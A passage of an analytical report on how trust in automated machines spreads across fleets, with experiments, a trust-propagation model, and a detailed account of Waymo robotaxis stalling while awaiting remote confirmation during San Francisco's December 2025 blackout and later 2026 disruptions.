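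Most of the evidence regulators could use for a fuller standard comes from virtual reality, which can make pedestrians seem more or less cautious than they are on real roads. Participants in the linked-display experiment misjudged distance or time in 13 of the 29 collisions, partly because of the limits of the simulation. Kaleefathullah and colleagues excluded seven people who repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not yielding, because they considered this behaviour unrealistic, but the results were similar when those people were included. By contrast, *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) compared a real crossing with a virtual copy and found that people were more cautious in the virtual one.

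The instructions participants receive also affect results. In *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality study of pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, participants read beforehand that a blinking strip meant the car intended to let them cross. People on a real street get no such briefing and may not notice the strip. In tests with real cars, safety limits how realistic the traffic can be. In *The Effectiveness of eHMI Displays on Pedestrian–Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, the car approached at about 4 mph (6 km/h) for safety, which gave participants far more time to read its display than they would have in city traffic.

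## Experiments on how trust spreads from one machine to others

Suppose a car's light band signals that it will yield, and a pedestrian steps out, but the car keeps going. The pedestrian would be wary of that car in future, but would also have to decide whether to trust the next one, which may belong to another company and run different software. Psychologists have studied this kind of decision since the early 1990s, mostly with gauges and simulated drones rather than cars.

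A person with component-specific trust judges each machine on its own record, so a failure lowers trust only in the machine that failed. When trust is system-wide, the person judges several machines as a unit, and a failure by one also lowers trust in the others. If the machines differ in reliability and fail independently, only component-specific trust can be calibrated.

### One faulty gauge among several

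In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), 36 people tracked a moving target, as if flying a drone, while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid that gave advice on whether something was wrong, which participants could follow or ignore. The aids were right 100, 85 or 75 percent of the time, according to a summary by Rice, Winter and colleagues in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (2016). Keller and Rice concluded that people combined their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system instead of evaluating each aid separately.

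People who average in this way trust the good machines too little and the poor one too much. The table shows the size of each error if one machine is right 70 percent of the time and the rest are always right.

| Number of machines | Average reliability | Excess trust in the poor machine (points) | Missing trust in each good machine (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 22.5 | 7.5 |
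| 8 | 96.25% | 26.25 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 99.7% | 29.7 | 0.3 |

In a large group, one faulty machine hardly lowers people's trust in the good ones, but people trust the faulty one almost as much as the rest. In a city with many automated cars, this excess trust in the faulty one could be the greater danger. The calculation assumes that every machine affects trust equally, but a dramatic failure may have a much larger effect.

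With only two gauges, the faulty aid made up half the system, so later experiments used more gauges. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges with aids that were right either 70 or 100 percent of the time. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

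Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges, each with an aid. Seven aids were perfect, and the eighth was right 70 percent of the time, with errors that were either all false alarms or all misses. The researchers measured compliance (acting when an aid raises an alarm) and reliance (assuming all is well when it doesn't). The poor aid lowered both compliance with and reliance on the seven perfect aids, and false alarms did more damage than misses. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) also published a journal article on the eight-gauge design, *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*.

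It seems doubtful that the same is true on roads, because a failure to brake can injure people, while a missed fault on a simulated gauge injures nobody. If it were true, a car that often brakes for nothing might harm the reputation of other automated cars more than one that sometimes fails to brake.

### Supervising four drones

*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) used a simulation of four drones, which is closer to supervising vehicles than watching gauges is. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) gives the details of the research. The drones flew to their targets without help, and software labelled each target vehicle as enemy or friendly. The 161 student participants could accept the label or first look at a photograph of the target for up to 2.5 seconds.

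All four drones were always right for some participants, while for others one was right only 70 percent of the time. The researchers told some people in each group how accurate the drones were and gave them feedback after every answer.

Without this information, people who had a faulty drone trusted all four about equally and checked their photographs about equally often. With it, their ratings of the faulty drone and the good ones differed more. Even so, Walliser and colleagues found that informed participants with one faulty drone rated the perfect drones as less trustworthy. They also checked more photographs, spent longer on them and made more mistakes. Shaw concluded that even perfect knowledge of each machine's performance may not prevent the effect.

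Checking every drone's photographs when only one drone is faulty wastes time. If each drone sends 25 photographs, the faulty one mislabels 7 or 8 on average. A person who checks only that drone's photographs could catch every error in at most 63 seconds. Checking all 100 takes up to 250 seconds and cannot reveal any more errors. If a remote assistant had a queue of stopped cars, the extra three minutes would delay everyone waiting.

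### Attempts to keep trust separate

The oldest experiments on this question had the opposite result. In 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Trust in the faulty subsystem fell without lowering trust in the other two.

Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, suggest two explanations. The first is that Lee and Moray's participants practised over several days, while most later experiments used students with little experience of the system. The second is that many later experiments put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, and a busy person may have little choice but to rely on all the automation or none of it. If either explanation is right, a trained remote assistant should do better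 than a student, unless many cars need help at once.

Making machines look different has not stopped trust from spreading between them. Margaret Kluck and colleagues found this in 2018 with four drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Lopez and colleagues tested different voices by having 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, by hand or through a voice assistant. One group had a single assistant for the whole house, and the other had four, each with its own name and voice. Everything worked for the first 12 trials, but in the next 48 the living-room lights responded correctly only 60 percent of the time.

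| Average trust, 0 to 100 | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. With one voice, trust in the other three rooms changed too, but it rose. Lopez and colleagues take this change as a sign of system-wide trust. However, those rooms worked perfectly throughout, so the people with one voice finished with the more accurate ratings. Perhaps the faulty living room made the others look better by comparison. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may have been calibrating their trust, but think this less likely. The number of voices made no significant difference to how often people used the automation.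 The experiment is therefore weak support for giving each machine its own character.

### Oxygen masks and fuel lights

Passengers know less than operators about the machines they depend on, and their distrust seems to spread easily. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, asked 98 Europeans to imagine a flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. They also rated the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screens lower, in most cases by nearly as much as the masks.

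Rice and colleagues repeated the survey with 94 Americans, then gave 120 more a version about a rental car. In this version, the low-fuel light came on although the tank was almost full. People who read about the faulty light reported less trust in the car's automation, which included the cruise control, reversing camera, power steering and antilock brakes. The main statistical test pooled the faulty light with these four devices, so it overstates how far distrust spread. How strongly people disliked automation failing was the only trait that predicted the spread; age, gender and income did not.

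Passengers may have good reason to connect the failed device with the others, though Winter and colleagues call this somewhat illogical. Oxygen masks and landing gear are separate devices, but the same airline maintains both. Similarly, a false fuel warning may be a sign that the rental company neglects its cars.

### How one person's trust changes another's

People also hear about machines from one another. In *Enabling Team of Teams*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) built a mathematical model of trust in teams with several people and several robots. Their trust inference and propagation model combines a person's direct experience of a robot with indirect experience from teammates.

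The model represents a person's trust in a robot as a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Roughly speaking, α counts evidence in the robot's favour and β counts evidence against it. The average level of trust is

t = α / (α + β)

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) used the same curve for one person and one robot, and explains the curve's advantages: it stays within the limits of a rating scale, represents uncertainty as well as a single value, and lets a failure change trust more than a success does.

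After direct experience, a success adds an amount s to α, and a failure adds an amount f to β. Now suppose a teammate's trust in the robot is r, and the person's trust in that teammate is w. If r is below t, the person adds

g × w × (t − r)

to β, where g sets how much the person is influenced by bad reports. If r is above t, a similar amount goes to α. A report therefore has more effect when it differs more from the person's own view and when the person trusts the teammate more.

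For example, an operator with α = 8 and β = 2 has a trust of 8/10 = 0.8 in a drone. If the drone misses a target and f = 2, β rises to 4 and trust falls to 8/12, or 0.67. A teammate then reports a trust of only 0.4 in the same drone. If w = 0.9 and g = 5, β rises by 5 × 0.9 × 0.267 = 1.2, and trust falls to 8/13.2, or 0.61. If an operator with ten times as much evidence (α = 80, β = 20) heard the same report without seeing the failure, their trust would fall only from 0.80 to 0.79.

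Guo and colleagues tested the model with 15 pairs of people who searched for targets with two drones, one right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. The model matched the participants' trust significantly better than one that used direct experience alone. This supports the idea that reports from teammates affect trust, but the study was small, and pairs of teammates are very different from a city where rumours and news spread.

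In the equations, hearing the same report again lowers the operator's trust from 0.61 to 0.57, although the drone has done nothing new. People may similarly treat ten news articles about one crash as more evidence than one article.

In this model, trust passes between people, and each robot has its own α and β. A simple extension would also let distrust pass between robots. When one drone fails, the operator could add c × f to the other drone's β, with c between 0 and 1. Trust is component-specific if c is 0, and the failure counts equally against both drones if c is 1. With c = 0.5, trust in the second drone would fall from 0.8 to 8/11, or 0.73, after the first drone's mistake. An experimenter could estimate c for each person and test whether training reduces it.

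AI agents differ in a similar way. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust as a reduction in checking that used resources. The agents gradually stopped checking a teammate with a good record, but resumed after a single failure. Some models then rechecked only the teammate that had failed, while others became more cautious towards the whole team. Trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and failures close together did more lasting harm than the same number spread out. Agents that kept checking everything hesitated longer and were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust. Xu and colleagues want machines in an ecosystem to trust one another appropriately. A buyer would need to know how widely a machine's distrust spreads before connecting it to a city's traffic system.

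### After another company's crash

The car market offers good evidence that one company's failure can hurt its rivals. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted software to cheat emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2019), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated that the scandal cut the annual sales of other German carmakers by 34.6 percent and lowered the value buyers placed on each of their cars by $2,057. A study of online complaints after recalls at Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler also found harm to rival brands, according to the American Marketing Association (2017). Rivals were most at risk when the brands were dominant, came from the same country or shared a name. Robotaxi services in one country, run by a handful of large companies, seem to meet the first two conditions.

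Evidence about automated cars is much weaker. The American motoring organisation AAA surveyed US drivers in late 2017 and again after Uber's crash in Tempe in March 2018. The share who would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63 to 73 percent, according to FI Magazine's *AAA* (2018). Among millennials it rose from 49 to 64 percent, Fortune (2018) reported. The question covered self-driving vehicles in general, so the rise suggests that people lost trust in more than Uber's cars. But a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system was also in a fatal crash that March, and AAA had no comparison group of people who had not heard the news.

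*Self-Driving Car Crashes Have Even Millennials Scared of Autonomous Tech* quoted an AAA official's conclusion that "any incident involving an autonomous vehicle is likely to shake consumer trust". Other polls suggest that "any" is too strong. Insurance Journal's *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* (2016) reported a Boston Consulting Group survey of more than 1,500 people in the United States, Germany and China, conducted after a fatal Tesla crash became public that year. The survey found no significant change in opinion over the previous year. CleanTechnica's *The Most Trusted Company For Self-Driving Tech?* (2018) reported that Tesla came first when the car-shopping company Autolist asked 1,326 people which company they trusted most for self-driving technology. Autolist ran that poll in spring 2018, after both of that year's crashes. Tesla's ranking does not rule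 out a general loss of trust, because a company can keep its place while trust in every company falls.

The damage may also be temporary. *YouTube AV 50K* (2018), an analysis of YouTube comments about automated vehicles, found that sentiment fell sharply in March 2018 and then recovered. However, people who comment on videos are not a representative sample of the public, and different people may have commented each month.

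Regulators can respond to one company without punishing the rest. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits, while rival Waymo kept operating in the city.

Researchers could measure the spread properly by asking people about each company separately, before and after one company has a crash, in cities with and without robotaxis. People who ride in robotaxis or cross in front of them every day have their own evidence, like the operator with α = 80, so another company's crash might change their opinion less. No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made this comparison. The nearest work is *Recent Surge in Public Interest in Transportation* (2024), which analysed posts on the Chinese network Weibo about Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go. Interest grew over time in places that did not yet have the service,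 but interest is different from trust. The study also had no data on the writers' ages and incomes, and it covered a shorter period than similar research.

Almost none of the evidence on how trust spreads between machines comes from real traffic. The laboratory experiments also used machines that failed far too often to be allowed on a road. In the smart-home study, the living-room lights were set to fail in about 19 of 48 trials. A city resident may never see a robotaxi crash and may hear about only one. The oxygen-mask surveys are closer to that situation because people responded to a single failure they had read about, but they knew it was imaginary.

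### When it makes sense to distrust the whole fleet

Whether distrust should spread depends on what the machines have in common. Suppose 5 percent of driving software has a serious fault in detecting people who cross at night. A car with the fault fails half the time in that situation, and a car without it fails 1 percent of the time. Before anyone has seen a failure, the chance that a given car will fail in that situation is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 3.5 percent.

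One car then fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that its software has the fault is 0.025/0.0345, or 72 percent. Another car with the same software has about a 37 percent chance of failing in the same situation, more than ten times as high as before. Distrusting the whole fleet is reasonable here, and it would be wrong to keep trusting a car because it had never made a mistake.

A rival's car with unrelated software still has a 3.5 percent chance of failing, so distrusting it would be an error. But if there is a 20 percent chance that the rival bought the faulty part from the same supplier, its car's chance of failing is 0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 3.5, or about 10 percent. Most people don't know which companies share suppliers, so some distrust of other companies is sensible until somebody finds the cause.

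A car's brand can mislead people about which company is responsible for its automated driving. Anyone who avoided Volvos after the Tempe crash would have blamed the wrong company, because Uber's software was driving.

Software updates can also make a fleet's record, good or bad, out of date. An update can reach every car within days, and it may fix an old fault or introduce a new one. Ideally, trust would depend on the software version, but pedestrians cannot see which version a car is running.

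### Labels, displays and incident reports

AAA has called for common names for automated driving features because companies sell similar systems under many names. Common names would help drivers know what a car can do, but they might also encourage people to assume that all cars with the same label are equally reliable. A label would be more useful if it also named the company behind the driving software, which would help people distinguish Uber from Volvo.

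Reliability displays are more useful in control rooms than on streets. A pedestrian has only a few seconds to decide whether to cross, and could do little with knowing that a car fails once in 100,000 crossings rather than once in 10,000. A remote assistant could use a screen that groups cars by software version and marks every car that shares a newly discovered fault. The drone experiments suggest that such a screen would help the assistant judge each group better but might not stop the assistant from checking cars needlessly. The screen should probably also recommend which cars to check first.

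*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) goes further and proposes using indirect signs to estimate, during a mission, how much people trust each robot and the team as a whole. The robots would adapt their behaviour when trust fell too low for the task, and people would take over decisions that involve value judgements. This might work in a small search team, but on a street a car would have to estimate the trust of strangers it sees for only a few seconds.

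Incident reports could do the most to stop distrust from spreading too far if they explain the cause and identify which other vehicles share it. By contrast, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes how, after its 2023 crash, Cruise did not tell the press that its car had dragged a pedestrian and, when it met officials the next day, left the video to "speak for itself". The state later demanded the full video and suspended the company's permits. Concealment like this gives people a reason to doubt other companies, because they cannot tell who else is leaving things out.

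Companies also have reasons to say little. The recall study suggested that advertisements apologising for a fault can draw more attention to it. Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, in *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, studied Cruise's posts on X and the public's replies. Replies were more positive when the company's messages changed along with the public's view of who was responsible. But a skilful message can improve the public mood without making the cars safer, so the trust it restores may not be deserved. An independent investigator has less to gain from reassuring people, and can also tell them when another company's cars have the same fault.

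## San Francisco, December 2025: robotaxis waiting for human confirmation in a blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars on the affected streets. The cars could drive through junctions with dead signals, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant first. By early evening, requests were coming in faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply.

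Most of the detail comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis as a passenger service. Waymo (2026) filed its account on 30 January. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments.

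### Hour by hour

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars pass them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic; firefighters move it to let other crews in |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power; emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline for first responders |
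| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual volume, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets, and a stopped Waymo blocks its way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call the hotline to have that car moved |
| 5:32 pm | Fire crews set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area; a Waymo later blocks one of the crews |
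| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls the hotline about the car on Grant Avenue, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again to ask when somebody will reach the car blocking the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi incidents than at any other time that day |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still off |

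The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city does not report what happened to the patient.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They had 1,593 stoppages, about two per car. The commission defines a stoppage as a halt of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Some later accounts mistook the number of stoppages for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) made the same mistake in its summary of a public hearing.

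After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other 62 to 64 cases (counts differ), though some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic. The cars also passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's 23 December blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. If all 1,593 stops of two minutes or more had happened at dark signals, and no car had stopped twice at the same one, the cars would have stopped at up to 23 percent of the dark signals they passed. The true share must be lower, because some stops had other causes.

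### Where the two accounts differ

Waymo says the trouble began at about 5 pm. The city's records start more than two and a half hours earlier, with the car at the substation. Both accounts may be accurate, because one car in the wrong place can delay a fire crew while barely affecting a large fleet's statistics.

They also differ on when the trouble ended. Suspending the service stopped new rides, but the cars already on the street still had to leave. Dispatchers were calling the hotline until about 8 pm. They made 31 calls in five hours, one of them 53 minutes long, and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

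The dispatchers' calls totalled 156 minutes over a 300-minute period, including time on hold, so on average they kept only half a telephone line busy. Two or three people with no other duties could probably have answered nearly all of them immediately, although that alone would not have moved the cars. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after a text message from the mayor.

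Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, but the city documented at least four such incidents. SFMTA thinks the real number is higher because crews put emergency work before paperwork. It found 42 separate reports of robotaxi incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of these 42, a stopped Waymo blocked a city bus or tram, delaying one by 41 minutes.

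The city is cautious about drawing conclusions from these figures. Its staff keep records to run emergency services, and they could not easily separate the harm caused by the cars from that caused by the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40 percent that day and calls to the fire department by 58 percent, and the large majority of the emergency calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. The comparison of 42 incidents with six therefore mixes the two causes. The ambulance case is better evidence because the city can identify a specific car that was in the way and the times of the calls about it.

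Waymo argues that the 1,593 stops do not measure its effect on traffic, because the count includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion or behind another driver. That is fair, but the company treats the length and location of each stop as confidential, so the city cannot check how many of them affected traffic.

Waymo and the city disagree most sharply over what should follow. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue to address in the current rulemaking, and described the evening as a novel challenge. The city replied that blackouts and earthquakes are certain to happen again. It asked for compulsory emergency plans scaled to each fleet's size, joint exercises to test them, and data on stoppages. The city considers preparing for a larger fleet in a worse disaster more important than working out exactly how much delay the cars caused in December.

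### Why the cars waited

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The request for confirmation was an extra precaution from the company's early days, when it had far fewer cars. When an assistant answers promptly, the request delays the car by a few seconds and may catch an occasional mistake. If the answer takes ten minutes, the car blocks a lane for that long, which mostly affects the people behind it.

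The rule each car followed did not account for how many other cars were requesting help. An assistant's answer was about as useful at 5:30 pm as at noon, but waiting for it had become far more disruptive. A better rule would make cars less likely to send a request as the queue grows, or have them pull over before sending it.

Waymo's assistants had slightly less than the final authority that Xu and colleagues want people to keep, because the cars can reject their advice, but a car that had requested confirmation would not go without it. A network that depends on human decisions can move only as fast as people make them. The controller's order above Lake Constance in 2002 came late because he was working at two desks alone. In San Francisco, the cars waited for confirmation of manoeuvres that their software could often have handled without it.

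### How many cars one assistant can look after

Robotics researchers have a measure for this, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced in 2003 under the name fan-out. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it once. Then

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The first term is the number of machines that can run alone while the person deals with another, and the 1 adds the machine the person is dealing with. The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative, because Waymo has not published its own figures.

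Suppose a car drives for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds. Fan-out, the number of cars one assistant can look after, is then 1,200/30 + 1, or 41. In a blackout, the same car may meet a dark signal and send a request every minute, which reduces fan-out to 60/30 + 1, or 3. Looking after 41 cars now takes 14 assistants, even though the car drives as well and the assistant works as fast as before.

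A second example shows how quickly the delay builds up. Twenty assistants who take 30 seconds per request can answer 40 a minute. If 60 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A car that joins at that point waits 600/40, or 15 minutes. If arrivals then drop to 30 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes an hour to clear.

This second example assumes that new requests keep coming at the same rate. In a real fleet, a waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing. Fan-out limits how many cars the assistants can keep going. With a fan-out of 3, twenty assistants can keep 60 cars going. If 400 cars are in the blackout, about 40 are driving at any moment, 20 have an assistant's attention and 340 are standing still, each for eight and a half minutes at a time. Sending more cars into the area would add only to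 the number standing still.

### When one event triggers every request

A company that watched its cars only on ordinary days would have little reason to hire for such an evening. If 1,000 cars each send a request every 20 minutes on average, independently of one another, the control room receives about 50 requests a minute. For independent events, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, here about 7. A staff of 36 assistants, who can answer 72 requests a minute between them, will keep up in all but a few minutes out of every thousand.

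A larger fleet makes the room look even safer. With 10,000 cars, requests average 500 a minute with a standard deviation of about 22, so the same protection needs roughly 13 percent spare capacity, compared with over 40 percent for the smaller fleet. Each new car therefore seems to need less human help than the last.

Now the power fails in one district, and 200 of the original 1,000 cars each start sending a request every minute. With 40 a minute from the rest of the fleet, the total is 240, more than three times what the room can handle. In the independent model, this is 27 standard deviations above the average and would almost never happen. The model fails because the blackout causes the extra requests together. A larger fleet does not help, since more of its cars will be in the district without power.

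The blackout also weakened several of the defences against its effects. It cut power at Waymo's facilities, congested the roads retrieval crews had to use, and gave the city's dispatchers more emergencies to handle while they were on hold. Remote takeover, which Xu and colleagues propose as a backup, would have stretched the staff further. About a hundred robotaxis stopped together in Wuhan three months later in a similar common-cause failure.

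### Cars that block each other

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, offered three possible explanations before Waymo published its own. The local mobile network might have failed, leaving cars unable to reach an assistant. The assistants might have given advice that the cars' software rejected. Or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many, which could cause worse delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the third explanation best, although a staff shortage alone would also produce a backlog.

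Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. When this happens, the order in which assistants answer the cars matters a great deal. If five cars are lined up at a dark signal and an assistant answers the fourth one first, no car moves. By the time the three in front have gone, the junction may look different and the fourth car may need to send its request again. Answering the first car lets the line start moving at once. An assistant can only do this if the screen shows which car is blocking which, and Smith doubts that a company can manage it while treating every car as independent. Xu and colleagues criticize research on single cars for the same reason, and here the criticism applies to a fleet whose software all comes from one company.

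Smith also argues that a car counts as SAE Level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for help, or if it reaches a minimal risk condition. A car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably only Level 3. The Level 3 label fits awkwardly, because it requires a person who is ready to take over the driving, and Waymo's assistants do not drive. But Smith's underlying complaint is sound, since a car that blocks a junction may still satisfy SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition. Smith has been asking SAE for four years to set a minimum standard for that condition, which would address the problem whatever the car's level.

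Smith also argues that this was foreseeable. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning that allows for lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews, and roads full of stopped vehicles. A federal advisory committee, since disbanded, had recommended similar planning in late 2024.

### What Waymo has disclosed about its remote staff

About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published on 17 February. That is about 43 cars per assistant, though not all the cars are on the road at once. Assistants do not watch the cars continuously. The 70 include a US-based Event Response Team that handles crashes and emergency services. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), in February only this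 team could move a stopped car. The assistance centres are in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines.

Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 40 a minute. If a request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute, or roughly three or four for every ride, which looks ample for ordinary demand. But if 300 of the 829 cars in the blackout had each sent one request a minute, they would have needed more than twice the capacity of the whole worldwide staff.

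In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that number, nobody outside a company can calculate fan-out or judge whether 70 assistants are enough.

Markey's report concentrates on where the assistants work. Half of Waymo's assistants are overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. A signal between a car and an overseas centre typically takes 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for a centre in the United States. Licensing and signal delay had little to do with the blackout, when cars waited many minutes and an extra tenth of a second made no difference, but they may be real concerns when a car needs advice in moving traffic.

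According to the report, federal investigators also found that an assistant gave a Waymo wrong information, and the car then passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Human confirmation is a safeguard, but it can introduce errors, so removing some of it would not necessarily make the cars more dangerous. Markey asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and announced plans for a law on remote assistance (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

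### Fixes, and a hearing at City Hall

Waymo had made two changes to its systems by the end of January. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead signals rise suddenly, so managers can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so they send fewer requests.

The second change addresses the root of the problem by lengthening neglect time. In the earlier illustration, if a car sent a request at one dark signal in ten, it would drive for ten minutes between requests, and fan-out would rise from 3 to 21. Achieving the same effect by hiring would take seven times the staff. However, the car would have to decide alone at the other nine signals. Waymo has some grounds for thinking its cars can do this, since they passed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout.

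City supervisors questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. The company apologised and took responsibility for the communication failures. It agreed that first responders should not have to act as its breakdown service, and described extra training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems. SFCTA lists details that Waymo's representatives would not disclose, including how long stopped cars had blocked traffic and when the company would have more capacity to respond. They also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although Waymo had published both totals two weeks earlier.

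The fire and emergency departments wanted the city's "avoid the area" messages to go straight into Waymo's software. On the evening of the blackout, a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the first such message about the Grant Avenue fire. At the hearing, Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, would not commit to the direct link, KQED reported. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, said afterwards that the company's support system was adequate for ordinary days but not for disasters. Calculations based on independent requests lead to much the same conclusion.

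### California's new rules

The state has since made part of this compulsory. On 28 April 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations, which also implement a 2024 law, AB 1777. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area to robotaxis electronically, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the rules also require companies to train remote staff and report immobilised vehicles, and let the DMV limit a company's fleet size or the weather it may operate in. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026).

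The geofencing rule settles one kind of conflict in advance, much as aviation did after Überlingen. Inside the closed area, the fire chief's order takes priority over the passenger's destination and the car's route. The rule would have helped at the Grant Avenue fire, where Waymo would have had to direct its cars away by 5:34 pm, nine minutes before the dispatcher called about the car in the road.

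An order to clear an area works less well in a citywide blackout. A car that is waiting for an assistant, or stuck behind another car, may be unable to leave. Clearing a large area would also send every car there towards the same few exits at once, and some would need help on the way. The 30-second rule is limited too, because a company can comply by answering the telephone while the car stays where it is. The power to limit fleet size may be the most useful, because it lets the state match the number of cars to a company's capacity to rescue them.

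### The Fourth of July and the November storm

On 4 July 2026, three days after the emergency provisions took effect, Waymo's cars clogged San Francisco's streets again. After fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of them stopped in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. ABC7 San Francisco reported in *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) that some ran out of power and needed towing. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, pointed out that a car without a connection cannot get help. Even when the cars are connected, a few dozen assistants cannot free a hundred of them at once.

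Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the cars had stopped in traffic lanes and ultimately brought traffic to a standstill. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Lurie wanted companies to prove they can cope with such events before deploying cars at them. Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, also blamed Waymo. Waymo replied that it had served the Super Bowl and World Cup matches successfully. As in December, it is hard to say how much of the jam the cars caused.

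Rain disrupted Waymo's service on 18 November 2026. At about 10:20 am, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few lanes still open to other drivers. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that a passenger elsewhere in the city wrote of spending an hour and a half in a car that had pulled over more than ten times. The passenger could not reach support and guessed that too many people were calling. Waymo paused the service at about 11 am. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

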